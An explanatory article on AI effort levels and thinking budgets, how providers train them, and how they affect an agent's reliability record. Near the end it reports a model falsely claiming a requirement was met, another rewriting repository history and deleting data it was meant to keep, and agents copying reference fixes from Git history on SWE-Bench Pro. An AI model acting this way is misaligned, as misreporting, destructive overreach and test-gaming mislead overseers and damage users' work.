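# Reasoning effort and thinking budgets: how the setting changes an AI agent's reliability, and whether a past record still holds

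## What effort settings are and what a reliability record measures

An effort setting controls how much work an AI model puts into a response, especially how much it reasons before answering. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offer a few named levels for their Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The operator, the person or organisation that deploys the model, picks one. Higher levels generally cost more and take longer, so operators have an ongoing reason to turn the setting down.

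Suppose a mail-order company uses an AI agent, set to high effort, to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the return against the company's rules, and pays or refuses. A clerk checks every decision for three months and finds that the agent got 450 of 500 right. Because no refund in this queue exceeds 50 euros, the company calculates that the mistakes cost less than the clerk and lets the agent work unsupervised. After seeing the monthly bill, someone changes the effort setting from "high" to "low". The model, its instructions and its tools stay the same. Can the company still use the 500 checked decisions to estimate how often the agent will be wrong?

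Nobody has checked any decisions made at low effort. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Effort*, the low level saves a lot of money but reduces capability somewhat. Nobody will know how much it reduces capability on this company's refunds until someone checks the low-effort decisions.

### Tokens, agents and runs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one, and providers charge by the token. A reasoning model works through the problem in writing before it writes its answer, and the tokens it produces while doing so are called reasoning tokens. Anthropic and Google call this activity "thinking", and OpenAI calls it "reasoning". In a code sample in Google's developer guide *Thinking*, a Gemini model solves the school-level equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0, and 886 of the 1,525 tokens in the whole exchange are reasoning tokens. OpenAI says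 a response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

Users pay for these tokens but usually don't see them. OpenAI withholds the reasoning text and bills it as output. Anthropic returns either a summary or nothing, and charges for the full reasoning either way. In the sample bill in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, 312 of the 348 output tokens are reasoning. Lowering the effort setting can therefore remove much of the reasoning an operator was paying for without obviously changing the replies. Anthropic notes that effort barely changes the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies. A manager at the refund company who reads only the agent's messages to customers might not notice that the setting had changed.

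An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions such as looking up an order. It also returns the results to the model, keeps the history and stops when the task is over. A run is one complete attempt at one task. A refund might take eight or ten requests to the model, and current models can reason between tool calls as well as at the start. Effort therefore affects the whole run, including the step where the model reads the order record and has to detect that the item was bought in a final sale.

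### Four controls that operators confuse

The **effort level** is a named setting sent with a request. The provider writes it into the prompt, and the model, trained to respond to it, reasons more or less accordingly. Anthropic calls it a behavioural signal rather than a strict token budget. At low effort, Claude still reasons about hard problems, but less than it would at a higher level. Anthropic's setting also affects everything else the model writes, including tool calls. OpenAI describes its own more narrowly, as guidance on how much to think. Google calls the setting "thinking level".

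The effort level can change during a run. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* explains how a harness can raise effort for difficult steps and lower it for routine follow-ups, and several current Claude models allow the same. If such an agent is described as having run at high effort, that may be true of only some of its steps.

A **thinking budget** limits how many tokens the model may use to reason before it must answer. The two providers that offer budgets enforce them loosely. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the budget, which must be at least 1,024 tokens, as a target that the model may stop well short of. Google calls its version a soft limit. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, an operator can set the budget from 128 to 32,768 tokens. If the operator doesn't set one, the model chooses how long to reason, up to 8,192 tokens.

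Budgets are the older control, and both companies have moved away from them. Google switched to levels with Gemini 3, and Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onward reject requests that contain a budget. An agent whose record was built on a budget of 10,000 tokens therefore has no identical setting on a newer Claude model. Anthropic tells developers to expect the switch to change behaviour as well as syntax, because Claude reasons on every request when it has a fixed budget but may skip reasoning on inputs that look easy when it doesn't.

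That skipping comes from **adaptive thinking**, a mode in which the model decides on each request whether and how long to reason, using the effort level as guidance. This mode is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic, no effort level, including max, guarantees reasoning on every request. The model typically does most of its reasoning on the first request after new user input and may do none on later requests that only process a tool result. The amount per request also tends to shrink as a conversation grows. A line such as "Please think hard before responding" makes reasoning more likely on that turn, so editing the prompt can change the amount of reasoning even if the effort level stays the same. OpenAI's and Google's models adapt in a similar way, and Google warns developers that a Gemini model may answer some requests without reasoning even when they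 have set a level.

The **cap on total output** is the only hard limit of the four. It counts reasoning and answer together, and the provider's servers enforce it by cutting the model off. Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that the cap does not affect how the model divides up its effort. The model doesn't reason more briefly to fit a low cap, so it may be cut off before it has written any of the answer, and the operator still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI's sample code sets a cap of 300 tokens and includes a branch for the case where the model runs out while still reasoning. OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens.

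The cap can distort a comparison between effort levels. A cap that never mattered at low effort may cut responses short at high effort, where Anthropic says Claude is more likely to use up the allowance. An operator who counts those truncated runs as ordinary failures will mistakenly conclude that more reasoning made the agent worse. The cap also doesn't limit the cost of a whole run, because it applies to each request separately.

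OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also offer a standard and a pro mode, which are easy to mistake for effort settings. OpenAI treats the mode as independent of the effort level. Pro mode does more work and costs more at every effort level, so a log entry that records only "medium" effort doesn't show which mode was used.

### The levels on offer in December 2026

The table lists the available effort levels and the default for a selection of current models. The default applies when a developer's request doesn't specify a level. The Google rows follow *Berpikir*, the Indonesian edition of Google's thinking guide, which lists newer models than the English edition.

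| Provider | Model | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | low, medium, high, xhigh | high |
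| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon | low, medium, high | medium |

GPT-6 Astra has the same five effort levels as GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November, has four (Free Press Journal, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, 2026).

The same level name can mean different amounts of reasoning on different models. "High" is the top level on Gemini 4 Carbon, the second-highest on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and the middle of five on Claude Fable 5.2. Google's description of "high" has also changed. Its English guide, which does not yet list Hydrogen, defines "high" as the maximum thinking capacity, while the newer Indonesian edition describes it as a large budget and "xhigh" as the maximum. Even within one product line, Anthropic says that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as on Claude Sonnet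 5, and it tells developers to test the levels again.

Defaults matter because many operators never set an effort level. Leaving the setting out has the same effect as naming the default, so an agent can build up a long record at high effort without the word "high" appearing anywhere in its settings. The default is high on Claude Opus 5 but medium on Claude Opus 5.5, so if this agent moves from the first to the second, it drops to medium effort with no change of effort recorded in the operator's files.

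### Average accuracy and consistency

A reliability record is the results of an agent's past runs. Operators use it to decide which tasks to hand over without review and what share of the finished work a person should still check. Each result comes from a particular configuration of model version, effort setting, harness, tools, prompt and limits. All 500 results at the refund company come from one configuration, with effort set to high.

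The simplest measure in the record is average accuracy, here 450 correct out of 500, or 90%. With a sample of that size, the agent's true rate on similar requests probably lies between about 87% and 93%. That range allows for the chance that the sampled requests were unusually easy or hard, but not for a change in the effort setting.

Consistency is a separate quantity: how often the agent succeeds every time over several runs. If each run succeeds with probability 0.9 and the runs are independent, so that one result does not alter the odds of the next, the chance of five successes in a row is

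0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

An agent that gets each refund right 90% of the time gets through five without a mistake only 59% of the time, because the probabilities multiply. At 85% accuracy that chance falls to 44%, so a five-point drop in accuracy on each refund lowers the chance of getting all five right by about fifteen points.

Independence between runs is a strong assumption, and an operator can learn something about the agent from how the assumption fails. For example, two refund agents could both average 90% accuracy. One handles nine kinds of request correctly every time and always gets the tenth wrong, say orders that the customer paid for partly with a gift card. The other has a 10% chance of failing on any request, whatever its kind. If each agent runs the same request five times, with the request drawn evenly from the ten kinds, the first succeeds on all five runs with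 probability 90% and the second with probability 59%. Mixed cases fall in between. An agent that always succeeds on half the requests and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half also averages 90%, and it succeeds on all five runs about 66% of the time.

The company can send gift-card orders to the clerk and let the first agent do everything else. It can't tell in advance which requests the second agent will get wrong, though running a request twice and comparing the answers would catch some of the errors. After Christmas, when gift-card orders arrive in bunches, the first agent may fail ten times in a morning, while the second will fail about as often as before.

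An operator cannot tell the two apart from a record with one run per request, because both show up as 450 out of 500. To see the difference, the operator has to run the same requests several times, or at least sort the failures by kind. The same is true when the company switches from high to low effort. If it checked another 500 decisions at low effort and found 450 of them right, the success rate would still be 90%, but the agent might have gone from failing on gift cards to failing on any kind of request.

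## How effort levels and thinking budgets are built into a model

When someone at the refund company changes the setting from high to low, the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed, stay the same. The setting changes only the model's input text. During training, the model learned to reason at length when given the text for the high setting and briefly when given the text for the low one.

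### From the request to the prompt

The company's software sends the effort level in a separate field from the messages, and the provider's servers write it into the prompt. Anthropic documents this step for Claude, and developers can see its effect in their usage figures. Providers can store their processing of the start of a prompt and reuse it when a later request starts with the same text. In Anthropic's demonstration on Claude Opus 5.5, the second request in a conversation reuses 3,546 stored tokens. The third request changes the effort level from medium, the default, to low. It reuses no stored tokens because its prompt no longer matches the stored text.

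Anthropic's guide doesn't give the wording that goes into Claude's prompt. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have to disclose theirs because whoever runs the model needs the format. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka collected several examples in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's pair of open-weight models released in 2025, the system prompt (the instructions that precede the user's message) contains a line such as "Reasoning effort: high". Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, takes a number between 0 and 1, as in "Thinking effort level: 0.8". The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a longer text for the top mode of its V4 models. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the text begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and tells the model to write out every alternative it considers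 and rejects.

Raschka points out that pasting the same lines into any other model's prompt would not have the same effect, because the behaviour comes from training. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, measured what happens when a prompt states a limit that the model has not learned to follow. They gave Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, 198 graduate-level science questions from a test called GPQA Diamond, and stated a token limit in each prompt. Raising the limit 32-fold, from 512 to 16,384 tokens, increased the median reasoning length only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. The model kept within the tightest limit on 1.9% of attempts and within the loosest on 99.2%, largely because its usual length lies between the two. Including the prompt shortened typical reasoning by 12 to 17% compared with no prompt, but the number in it made almost no difference.

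### The reward behind an effort level

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result, the simplest score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. That score doesn't depend on length, so it doesn't penalize long reasoning.

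To teach effort levels, a developer puts a level into the prompt of each training attempt and charges for tokens at a rate that depends on the level:

reward = correctness − λ(e) × tokens

Correctness is 1 or 0, e is the requested effort, and λ(e) is the penalty per token, which shrinks from large to small as the effort rises. Raschka gives this as the likely form of Inkling's reward, but Thinking Machines Lab has not disclosed the exact formula or the penalty values.

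Suppose the refund agent can deal with a certain kind of request in two ways. It can glance at the order and decide, which takes 500 tokens and gives the right decision 70% of the time. Or it can work through the company's rules one by one, which takes 4,000 tokens and gives the right decision 90% of the time. Let 1,000 tokens cost 0.10 at low effort and 0.01 at high effort. The average rewards are then:

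| Approach | Right decisions | Tokens | Reward at low effort | Reward at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 500 | 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 | 0.70 − 0.005 = 0.695 |
| Long | 90% | 4,000 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.04 = 0.86 |

The long approach receives more reward at high effort, so training makes it more common there, while the short approach receives more at low effort. The two receive the same reward when the penalty is about 0.057 per 1,000 tokens, because the long approach gains 0.20 in accuracy for 3,500 extra tokens.

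The 0.65 in the low-effort column is uncomfortable for an operator because the short approach earns the higher reward at low effort, even though it gets 30 requests in 100 wrong and the long one gets only 10 wrong. The developer accepted those extra errors when setting λ, with a general mix of training tasks in mind and without knowing what a wrong refund costs this particular company.

By the same arithmetic, a model may still reason at length on low effort. If a request is so hard that the short approach always fails and the long one always succeeds, the long approach scores 0.60 at low effort and the short one scores −0.05. If both approaches are right 95% of the time, the short one scores higher at both effort levels, so a well-trained model should handle the request quickly even on high effort.

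Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, looked at eight actual models on the tasks that each one solved at every effort level. In these models, effort behaved more like a fixed multiplier on computation than like a budget that the model fits to the difficulty of the task. The example suggests one reason. At high effort, 3,500 wasted tokens lower the score by only 0.035, while a wrong answer lowers it by a full point, so training puts little pressure on a model to stop early on easy tasks.

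Developers can also teach the levels through supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to produce responses similar to finished examples. If the examples labelled "low" contain brief reasoning and those labelled "high" contain long reasoning, the model learns to match the length of its reasoning to the label without an explicit penalty for using tokens. A developer can combine this method with reinforcement learning, and Raschka suspects that OpenAI did so for gpt-oss and GPT-5.6.

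### Recipes that developers have published

Inkling is the clearest example of training with a penalty on tokens. According to Raschka, Thinking Machines Lab began with a small amount of supervised fine-tuning, then ran more than 30 million reinforcement-learning attempts, putting an effort value in the system message and adjusting the penalty per token to match. Because effort is a continuous number, an operator can choose any value on the scale instead of one of three or five named levels.

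The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training recipe that combines a per-token penalty with a hard limit on length. The effort setting also determines this limit. If an attempt reaches the limit, the training software stops it and gives it no reward for correctness. Below the limit, the small per-token penalty favours the shorter of two equally correct responses.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, penalised going over budget more harshly. As Raschka describes the method, the company first estimated a token budget for each training problem. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a right answer within the budget earned 1, a wrong one within the budget earned 0, and any response over the budget earned −1. A right answer that went over budget therefore scored worse than a wrong answer that stayed within it. Under this rule, a model about to run out of tokens scores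 best by giving some answer, even a guess. Moonshot used different scoring for agentic tasks and for tasks without a checkable answer, so the rule may have shaped an agent's behaviour less than it shaped answers to exam-style questions.

Moonshot trained separate versions of the model for these budgets. It started with a max-effort version on a generous budget, then tightened the budget to obtain a high-effort and a low-effort version. It did this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, then combined the resulting nine specialist models into the single model that operators use. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), the company's technical report, also describes reinforcement learning across these domains and multiple effort levels.

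DeepSeek followed a similar plan for V4 and explained the merging step in more detail. V4 has three modes: one that answers without reasoning, "Think High" and "Think Max". DeepSeek trained separate specialists for them, each with its own length penalty and its own context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. To merge the specialists, a single model, the student, writes its own attempts. At each token, training compares the probabilities that the student assigns to every possible next token with those that a specialist assigns, and adjusts the student to narrow the gap. DeepSeek writes the quantity to be minimised as

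loss = Σ wᵢ × D(student ‖ specialist i)

where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the student's probabilities lie from those of specialist i, and the weight wᵢ sets how much that specialist counts. DeepSeek merged more than ten specialists in this way, including some for subjects such as mathematics and programming. Raschka notes that the report doesn't explain exactly how the specialists for effort and those for subjects fit together.

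A merged model only approximates the specialists it learned from. An operator who chooses Think Max gets the merged model's imitation of the max-effort specialist, which may be closer on some kinds of tasks than on others.

The modes also need context windows of different sizes, and DeepSeek tested them with windows of about 8,000, 128,000 and 384,000 tokens. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a setup guide for software that runs open-weight models, tells operators to allow the full 384,000 for Think Max to avoid truncated responses. If the server is configured for less, long reasoning in this top mode may be cut off before it finishes.

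NVIDIA relied more on imitation for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has a regular mode, a medium-effort mode that reasons less, and a mode without reasoning. To create the medium-effort mode, NVIDIA trained Nemotron to imitate responses from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b set to medium effort. It then refined the mode with reinforcement learning, in which about 2.5% of the prompts asked for medium effort.

Alibaba trained Qwen3 to work with reasoning either on or off, with no levels in between, using a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. When an operator turns reasoning off, the software writes an empty reasoning section at the start of the model's reply. The model treats the reasoning as finished and continues with the answer. The software therefore determines whether the model reasons, whereas with a line in the system prompt the model could still open a reasoning section.

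### What the largest providers keep private

OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss and the format of its prompts, but not how it trained the effort levels of those models or of GPT-5.6. Raschka's educated guess, based on gpt-oss, is that the newer models also receive their level through the system prompt. Anthropic states that the effort value enters the prompt and describes how Claude behaves at each level, but its guide doesn't cover the training reward, the length penalties or the possible use of merged specialists. Google's developer guides likewise describe what its levels and budgets do, but not the training behind them.

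Operators of Claude, GPT and Gemini therefore can't look up how much accuracy the provider was willing to give up at "low". They also can't tell whether training lowered the score of long answers slightly, as a small token penalty does, or scored them below wrong answers, as Kimi K3's budget did on simple tasks. The two methods could produce the same average length but quite different behaviour near the limit.

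### Why a higher level can still do worse

A perfectly trained model would never do worse at a higher effort level, at least on the tasks it trained on. If the long approach to a task were less accurate than the short one, the model would get more reward by taking the short approach, which the reward allows even at high effort. The model would use extra length only where it improved accuracy enough to justify it.

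Real training falls short of that ideal because it improves the average reward over a huge mixture of tasks, from a limited number of attempts at each. A habit that helps on most tasks, such as checking every result again, can persist on the few where it does harm. The same weights also have to serve every effort level, so an adjustment that improves low-effort answers may disturb high-effort ones. Moonshot had a version of this problem with an earlier model, Kimi K2.5. According to Raschka's summary of the company's report, training with a fixed token budget can make a model so accustomed to short solutions that it no longer benefits from extra tokens. Moonshot therefore alternated between training phases with and without a budget, which cut the number of tokens by about 25 to 30% with little change in test scores.

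None of the published recipes includes a check that compares two effort levels task by task and rejects a model if it fails a task at high effort that it solves at low effort. Even if a developer ran such a check, it could use only its own tasks, which are unlikely to include this company's final-sale rules.

Sun and colleagues found that models failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort, though chance may explain many of these cases. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), a test of game development, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 19 of 47 tasks at high effort and 18 at maximum. This result gives no evidence that maximum effort is better, but the difference is too small to show that it is worse.

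### The same label on different models

Each developer chooses its own penalties, budgets and examples, so "high" on one model need not mean the same as "high" on another. High is the top of three levels on gpt-oss and the middle level on Kimi K3, between low and max. On GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, Sun and colleagues list high as the lowest level with any reasoning. An operator who moves an agent from gpt-oss to GLM-5.2 and keeps the setting at "high" therefore switches from the highest reasoning level to the lowest one above no reasoning.

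The lowest setting varies just as much between models. According to Moonshot AI's *Reasoning Effort*, Kimi K3 reasons at every level and runs at max by default. DeepSeek-V4's lowest mode does not reason. "Medium" is the middle level on gpt-oss and the lower of the two reasoning modes on Nemotron 3 Ultra.

The same effort setting can also give different results as a model's training continues. Beam's developers tested several saved versions of their model at a range of effort settings on DeepSWE, a set of software-engineering tasks. Reinforcement learning improved the trade-off between accuracy and tokens used, and extended the range of budgets over which further reasoning still helped.

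### Soft signals and hard cut-offs

An effort level guides how much work a model does, but no software counts tokens to enforce it. When this guidance fails, the model either uses far more tokens than the operator expected or stops before it has done enough work. Neither failure produces an error message. The operator can see excess token use in the bill, but a response that stopped too early looks ordinary unless someone checks the answer.

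Ordinary wording in a prompt is a soft signal too, and it can change accuracy as well as length. Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and prioritize reaching a usable answer early, then stopped it after 512 tokens on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. With the instruction, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 63.5%, and the median length the reasoning would have reached without the stop fell from 1,083 to 679 tokens.

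Software enforces a hard cut-off by counting the length of the reasoning and intervening at the limit, whatever point the model has reached. A cap on total output can leave the operator with no answer. Qwen3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra support a cut-off that ends only the reasoning. In Qwen3, the software stops the reasoning at the limit, inserts an instruction to stop thinking, and lets the model write its answer from what it has worked out so far. Alibaba reports that this ability emerged after the on/off training, without being explicitly trained.

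NVIDIA trained Nemotron to answer from unfinished reasoning. The developers took complete examples of reasoning, cut them at random points and attached the original final answers. They also excluded the inserted end-of-reasoning marker from the text that the model had to learn to produce, which presumably kept it from learning to stop at random. However, because the final answers came from complete reasoning, the examples gave the model no practice in telling the user that its reasoning had been cut short.

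Carlon and colleagues measured how much such a cut-off reduces accuracy. They stopped Qwen3-14B at different points on the same 500 MMLU-Pro questions and recorded which option it ranked as most likely at each point. That option was correct on 50.4% of the questions without any reasoning, 60.0% with a cut-off at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 tokens and 76.6% at 8,192 tokens. When the model could finish its reasoning, it reached 76.8%.

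Those averages don't show that a cut-off lowers accuracy only on the questions that take the model longest, because it has already finished the others. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's attempts were still running at 8,192 tokens. If the refund agent had such a limit, it might handle routine returns as well as before but make much worse decisions on complicated disputes. The model's confidence would be a poor guide to which decisions were wrong, because Carlon and colleagues found that wrong early answers often had most of the probability on the chosen option.

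Sometimes a cut-off has no effect, because the model never reaches it. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) compared sessions in which Claude Opus 5 wrote programs for robots with a thinking budget of either 32,000 or 4,000 tokens per request. The model used a median of 420 reasoning tokens per turn with the larger budget and 387 with the smaller. Its median totals while writing its first program were also similar, at 17,800 and 18,600 tokens respectively. An agent spreads its reasoning over many requests, and the budget applies to each separately. Cutting this agent's budget by seven-eighths would therefore have hardly changed how much it reasoned, so a record from before the cut would probably still be a fair guide.

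Operators who want to save money or meet a deadline can either lower the effort level or keep it high and cut the reasoning off at a set length. Carlon and colleagues compared the two approaches on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They let each model finish a question at low or medium effort, then cut off its high-effort reasoning on the same question after the same number of tokens. The lower-effort answers were more accurate by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points, depending on the model, level and test.

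At 512 tokens, most of that advantage came from lower-effort runs that had already finished. Where both runs were still going, the differences were smaller and sometimes favored the higher effort level. On these exam questions, the models had mainly learned to finish sooner at lower effort levels, and their reasoning was not clearly better or worse token for token. High effort could reach higher final accuracy, but only if the model had enough tokens to finish. An operator with a tight token limit would therefore do better to lower the effort level than to cut off a model running at a higher one.

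## How effort changes what an agent does during a run

On an exam question, effort affects only how long a model reasons and what it answers. During an agent's run, effort also affects which tools the agent calls, in what order, and when it stops.

According to Anthropic's developer guide, Claude at lower effort tends to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations into one call, and start work without announcing a plan. At higher effort, it may make more calls, explain its plan first, and describe its changes at length. Anthropic also warns that when the agent's prompt is long, Claude Haiku 5.5, its model for high-volume work, is more likely at low effort to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. A refund agent could skip the search for a customer's earlier claims and still write a polite, confident reply.

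Anthropic's guide gives no figures for these tendencies, but several research teams have counted what agents do at different levels.

### How many steps a run takes

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compared four effort levels of Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 110 programming tasks from spring 2026. The average run had 31.3 actions at low effort, 35.5 at medium, 39.8 at high and 54.4 at xhigh. More than half of the 23 additional actions between low and xhigh went into searching and reading the code. The number of actions after the agent's last productive step (a change to the code or a passing test) fell slightly, so the increase did not come from unproductive actions at the end of the run. GPT-5.5, in a different harness, averaged 24.2 actions at medium effort and 43.4 at xhigh.

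Sun and colleagues published a broader comparison in October 2026. They tested GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-5.6-luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and four open-weight models: GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For each model and benchmark, they changed the effort level and kept the tasks, prompts and harness the same. Two of the four benchmarks, AIME 2026 (30 competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (a science test), are exams that a model answers in a single response. The other two require an agent. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro asks the agent to fix or extend real software. They used a sample of 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, four from each of 11 projects.

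Agent runs are expensive, so Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per effort level and left out the max level for the GPT and Claude models. A single run is weak evidence about one task, but averages over many tasks are more dependable.

On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved at every effort level, GPT-5.6-sol averaged 14.7 calls to the model per run at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh. The longer runs produced no additional solutions in this set and cost more, partly because the model has to process the growing history again at each call.

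Higher effort doesn't lengthen every run. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, a 2026 study of coding agents, Claude Opus 5 took 9 turns at low effort and 31 at max to build the core of a business-management system. Building a drawing program took 65 turns at low effort and 46 at high. Each task's score was the same at every effort level. With only two tasks, the shorter run at high effort could be chance.

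The effect of effort on the number of turns also depends on the kind of work. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, varied the effort level of Kimi K3 on several benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software tasks, the average number of turns rose with effort. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, the number of turns hardly changed, but the model wrote more between turns as effort rose.

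The refund agent's work is much closer to the tasks in τ²-bench. At any effort level, it has to look up the order, check the rules, and pay or refuse. So if the company tracks only the number of tool calls, it may see no difference after switching from high to low effort, even though the agent reasons much less before each call.

Longer runs can also reach a limit set by the harness. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on computer tasks with a limit of 20 steps. Five did significantly better at high effort than at low, and four showed no clear change. The tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from a 13.5% pass rate at low effort to 3.0% at high effort, because it got caught in repetitive loops and reached the limit in 91.9% of its failed attempts. Low effort doesn't guarantee short runs. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), another test of tool use, all 11 of Claude Sonnet 5's failed runs at low effort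 reached the limit of 100 actions.

### Turning reasoning off

Some models let the operator turn reasoning off altogether, but this can make an agent more expensive to run. On tasks it solved at every effort level, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls per run with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. The runs without reasoning cost more than four times as much. Sun and colleagues don't say which of the two agent benchmarks the call counts come from.

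Zeng and colleagues found something similar with Kimi K3. On SWE-bench Verified and the retail part of τ²-bench, it wrote about 12 times as much visible text and tool input with reasoning off as at low effort. They also classified what the model was doing on each turn, and found that interpreting tool results took up a larger share of its visible output with reasoning off than at any other setting. When a model can't interpret those results in its reasoning, it apparently does so in its messages. Kimi K3's official levels all include reasoning, so an operator may not be able to run it with reasoning off.

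### How earlier reasoning affects the next action

Kimi K3 shows its full reasoning, so Zeng and colleagues could study what the model used it for. They sorted the reasoning and the visible output into eight kinds of activity, such as planning, retrieving information, interpreting a result, verifying, and recovering from a failure. One kind, "derive", means drawing a conclusion from information already available, for example by arithmetic. As effort rose, the share of the reasoning classified as "derive" fell or stayed nearly the same on all five sets of tasks.

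The activity that grew most depended on the task. It was verifying on SWE-bench Verified, retrieving information on the customer-service tasks, and interpreting results on MCP-Atlas and Claw-Eval, two benchmarks of general tool use. The mix of visible actions changed much less than the mix of activities in the reasoning.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether reasoning from earlier turns affects what the agent does next. They stopped Kimi K3 partway through a run, deleted all its earlier reasoning from the history, and let it produce the next action. They did this 16 times with the reasoning deleted and 16 times with it intact, because a model may choose different actions from the same starting point. They then measured how much any two actions differed:

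distance = 1 − (tokens that appear in both actions) / (tokens that appear in either)

Suppose one action is "refund order 881 full" and the other is "refund order 881 half", and count each word as one token. Three of the five different words appear in both, so the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. To compare the two sets of 16 actions, the researchers calculated:

shift = 2 × (average distance between the sets) − (average distance within the first set) − (average distance within the second set)

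If the agent always looks up the rules when it has its earlier reasoning and always pays immediately without it, and the two actions have no words in common, the shift is 2. If both sets contain the same mixture of actions, the shift is about zero, however varied the mixture is. To test whether chance could explain the difference, Zeng and colleagues shuffled the 32 actions into two random sets 2,000 times and counted how often these differed as much as the real ones.

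Deleting all earlier reasoning significantly changed the choice of next action on 25.0% of the turns tested on SWE-bench Verified and 37.9% on MCP-Atlas. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Deleting only the passages that a judging model had marked as redundant changed the choice significantly on 3.0% and 10.5% of turns, respectively. Sixteen samples per set are too few to detect small shifts, so the true shares may be higher.

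In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues deleted Kimi K3's reasoning on every turn while it worked. The share of tasks it solved fell from 89.0% to 73.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 65.0% to 56.0% on MCP-Atlas.

Deleting reasoning is a more drastic change than lowering the effort level, because a low-effort agent still has whatever reasoning it wrote. These percentages therefore don't predict the effect of switching from high to low effort, but they do show that an agent's reasoning at one step influences its actions at later ones. This gives operators a reason to check whether their harness keeps earlier reasoning. If the harness starts discarding it to save tokens, the agent may act differently even at the same effort level.

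### Checking its own work

Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in agents' runs on 30 tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. They compared the lowest effort level that includes reasoning with the highest. Of ten groups of behaviour, evaluation, which includes the agent's checks on its own work, changed the most. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models made more checks on average at the higher level, both on tasks they passed at both levels and on tasks they failed at both. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's average rose from 6.6 to 12.3 checks on tasks it passed at both levels and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

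These labels may overstate the change, because an agent that explains itself more at high effort gives the labelling model more statements about checking, whether or not it checks more. Badertdinov and Golubev avoided this problem by counting commands. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected its changes after its last edit in 12.7% of runs at low effort and 66.8% at xhigh. This is good evidence that this model does check more at higher effort on these tasks.

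More checking doesn't always help. On a Terminal-Bench task about inserting DNA, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but the benchmark's test found that it didn't. The low-effort run passed. On a task to remove sensitive data from a software repository, GLM-5.2's max-effort run included more checks than its lower-effort run, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted something it was supposed to preserve. An agent can check its work only against its own understanding of the task, so if the refund agent has misread the rule on final sales, it can confirm the wrong decision repeatedly.

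### Copying the answer

In SWE-Bench Pro, higher effort also led agents to a shortcut. The benchmark's tasks come from changes that programmers have already made to public software projects. The agent gets the project as it was before the change, and hidden tests check whether its version works. But the original test environment also contained the project's history in Git, a system that records changes to software. That history included the programmers' own solution (the reference fix) and other later changes, so an agent could find the solution with ordinary commands and copy it.

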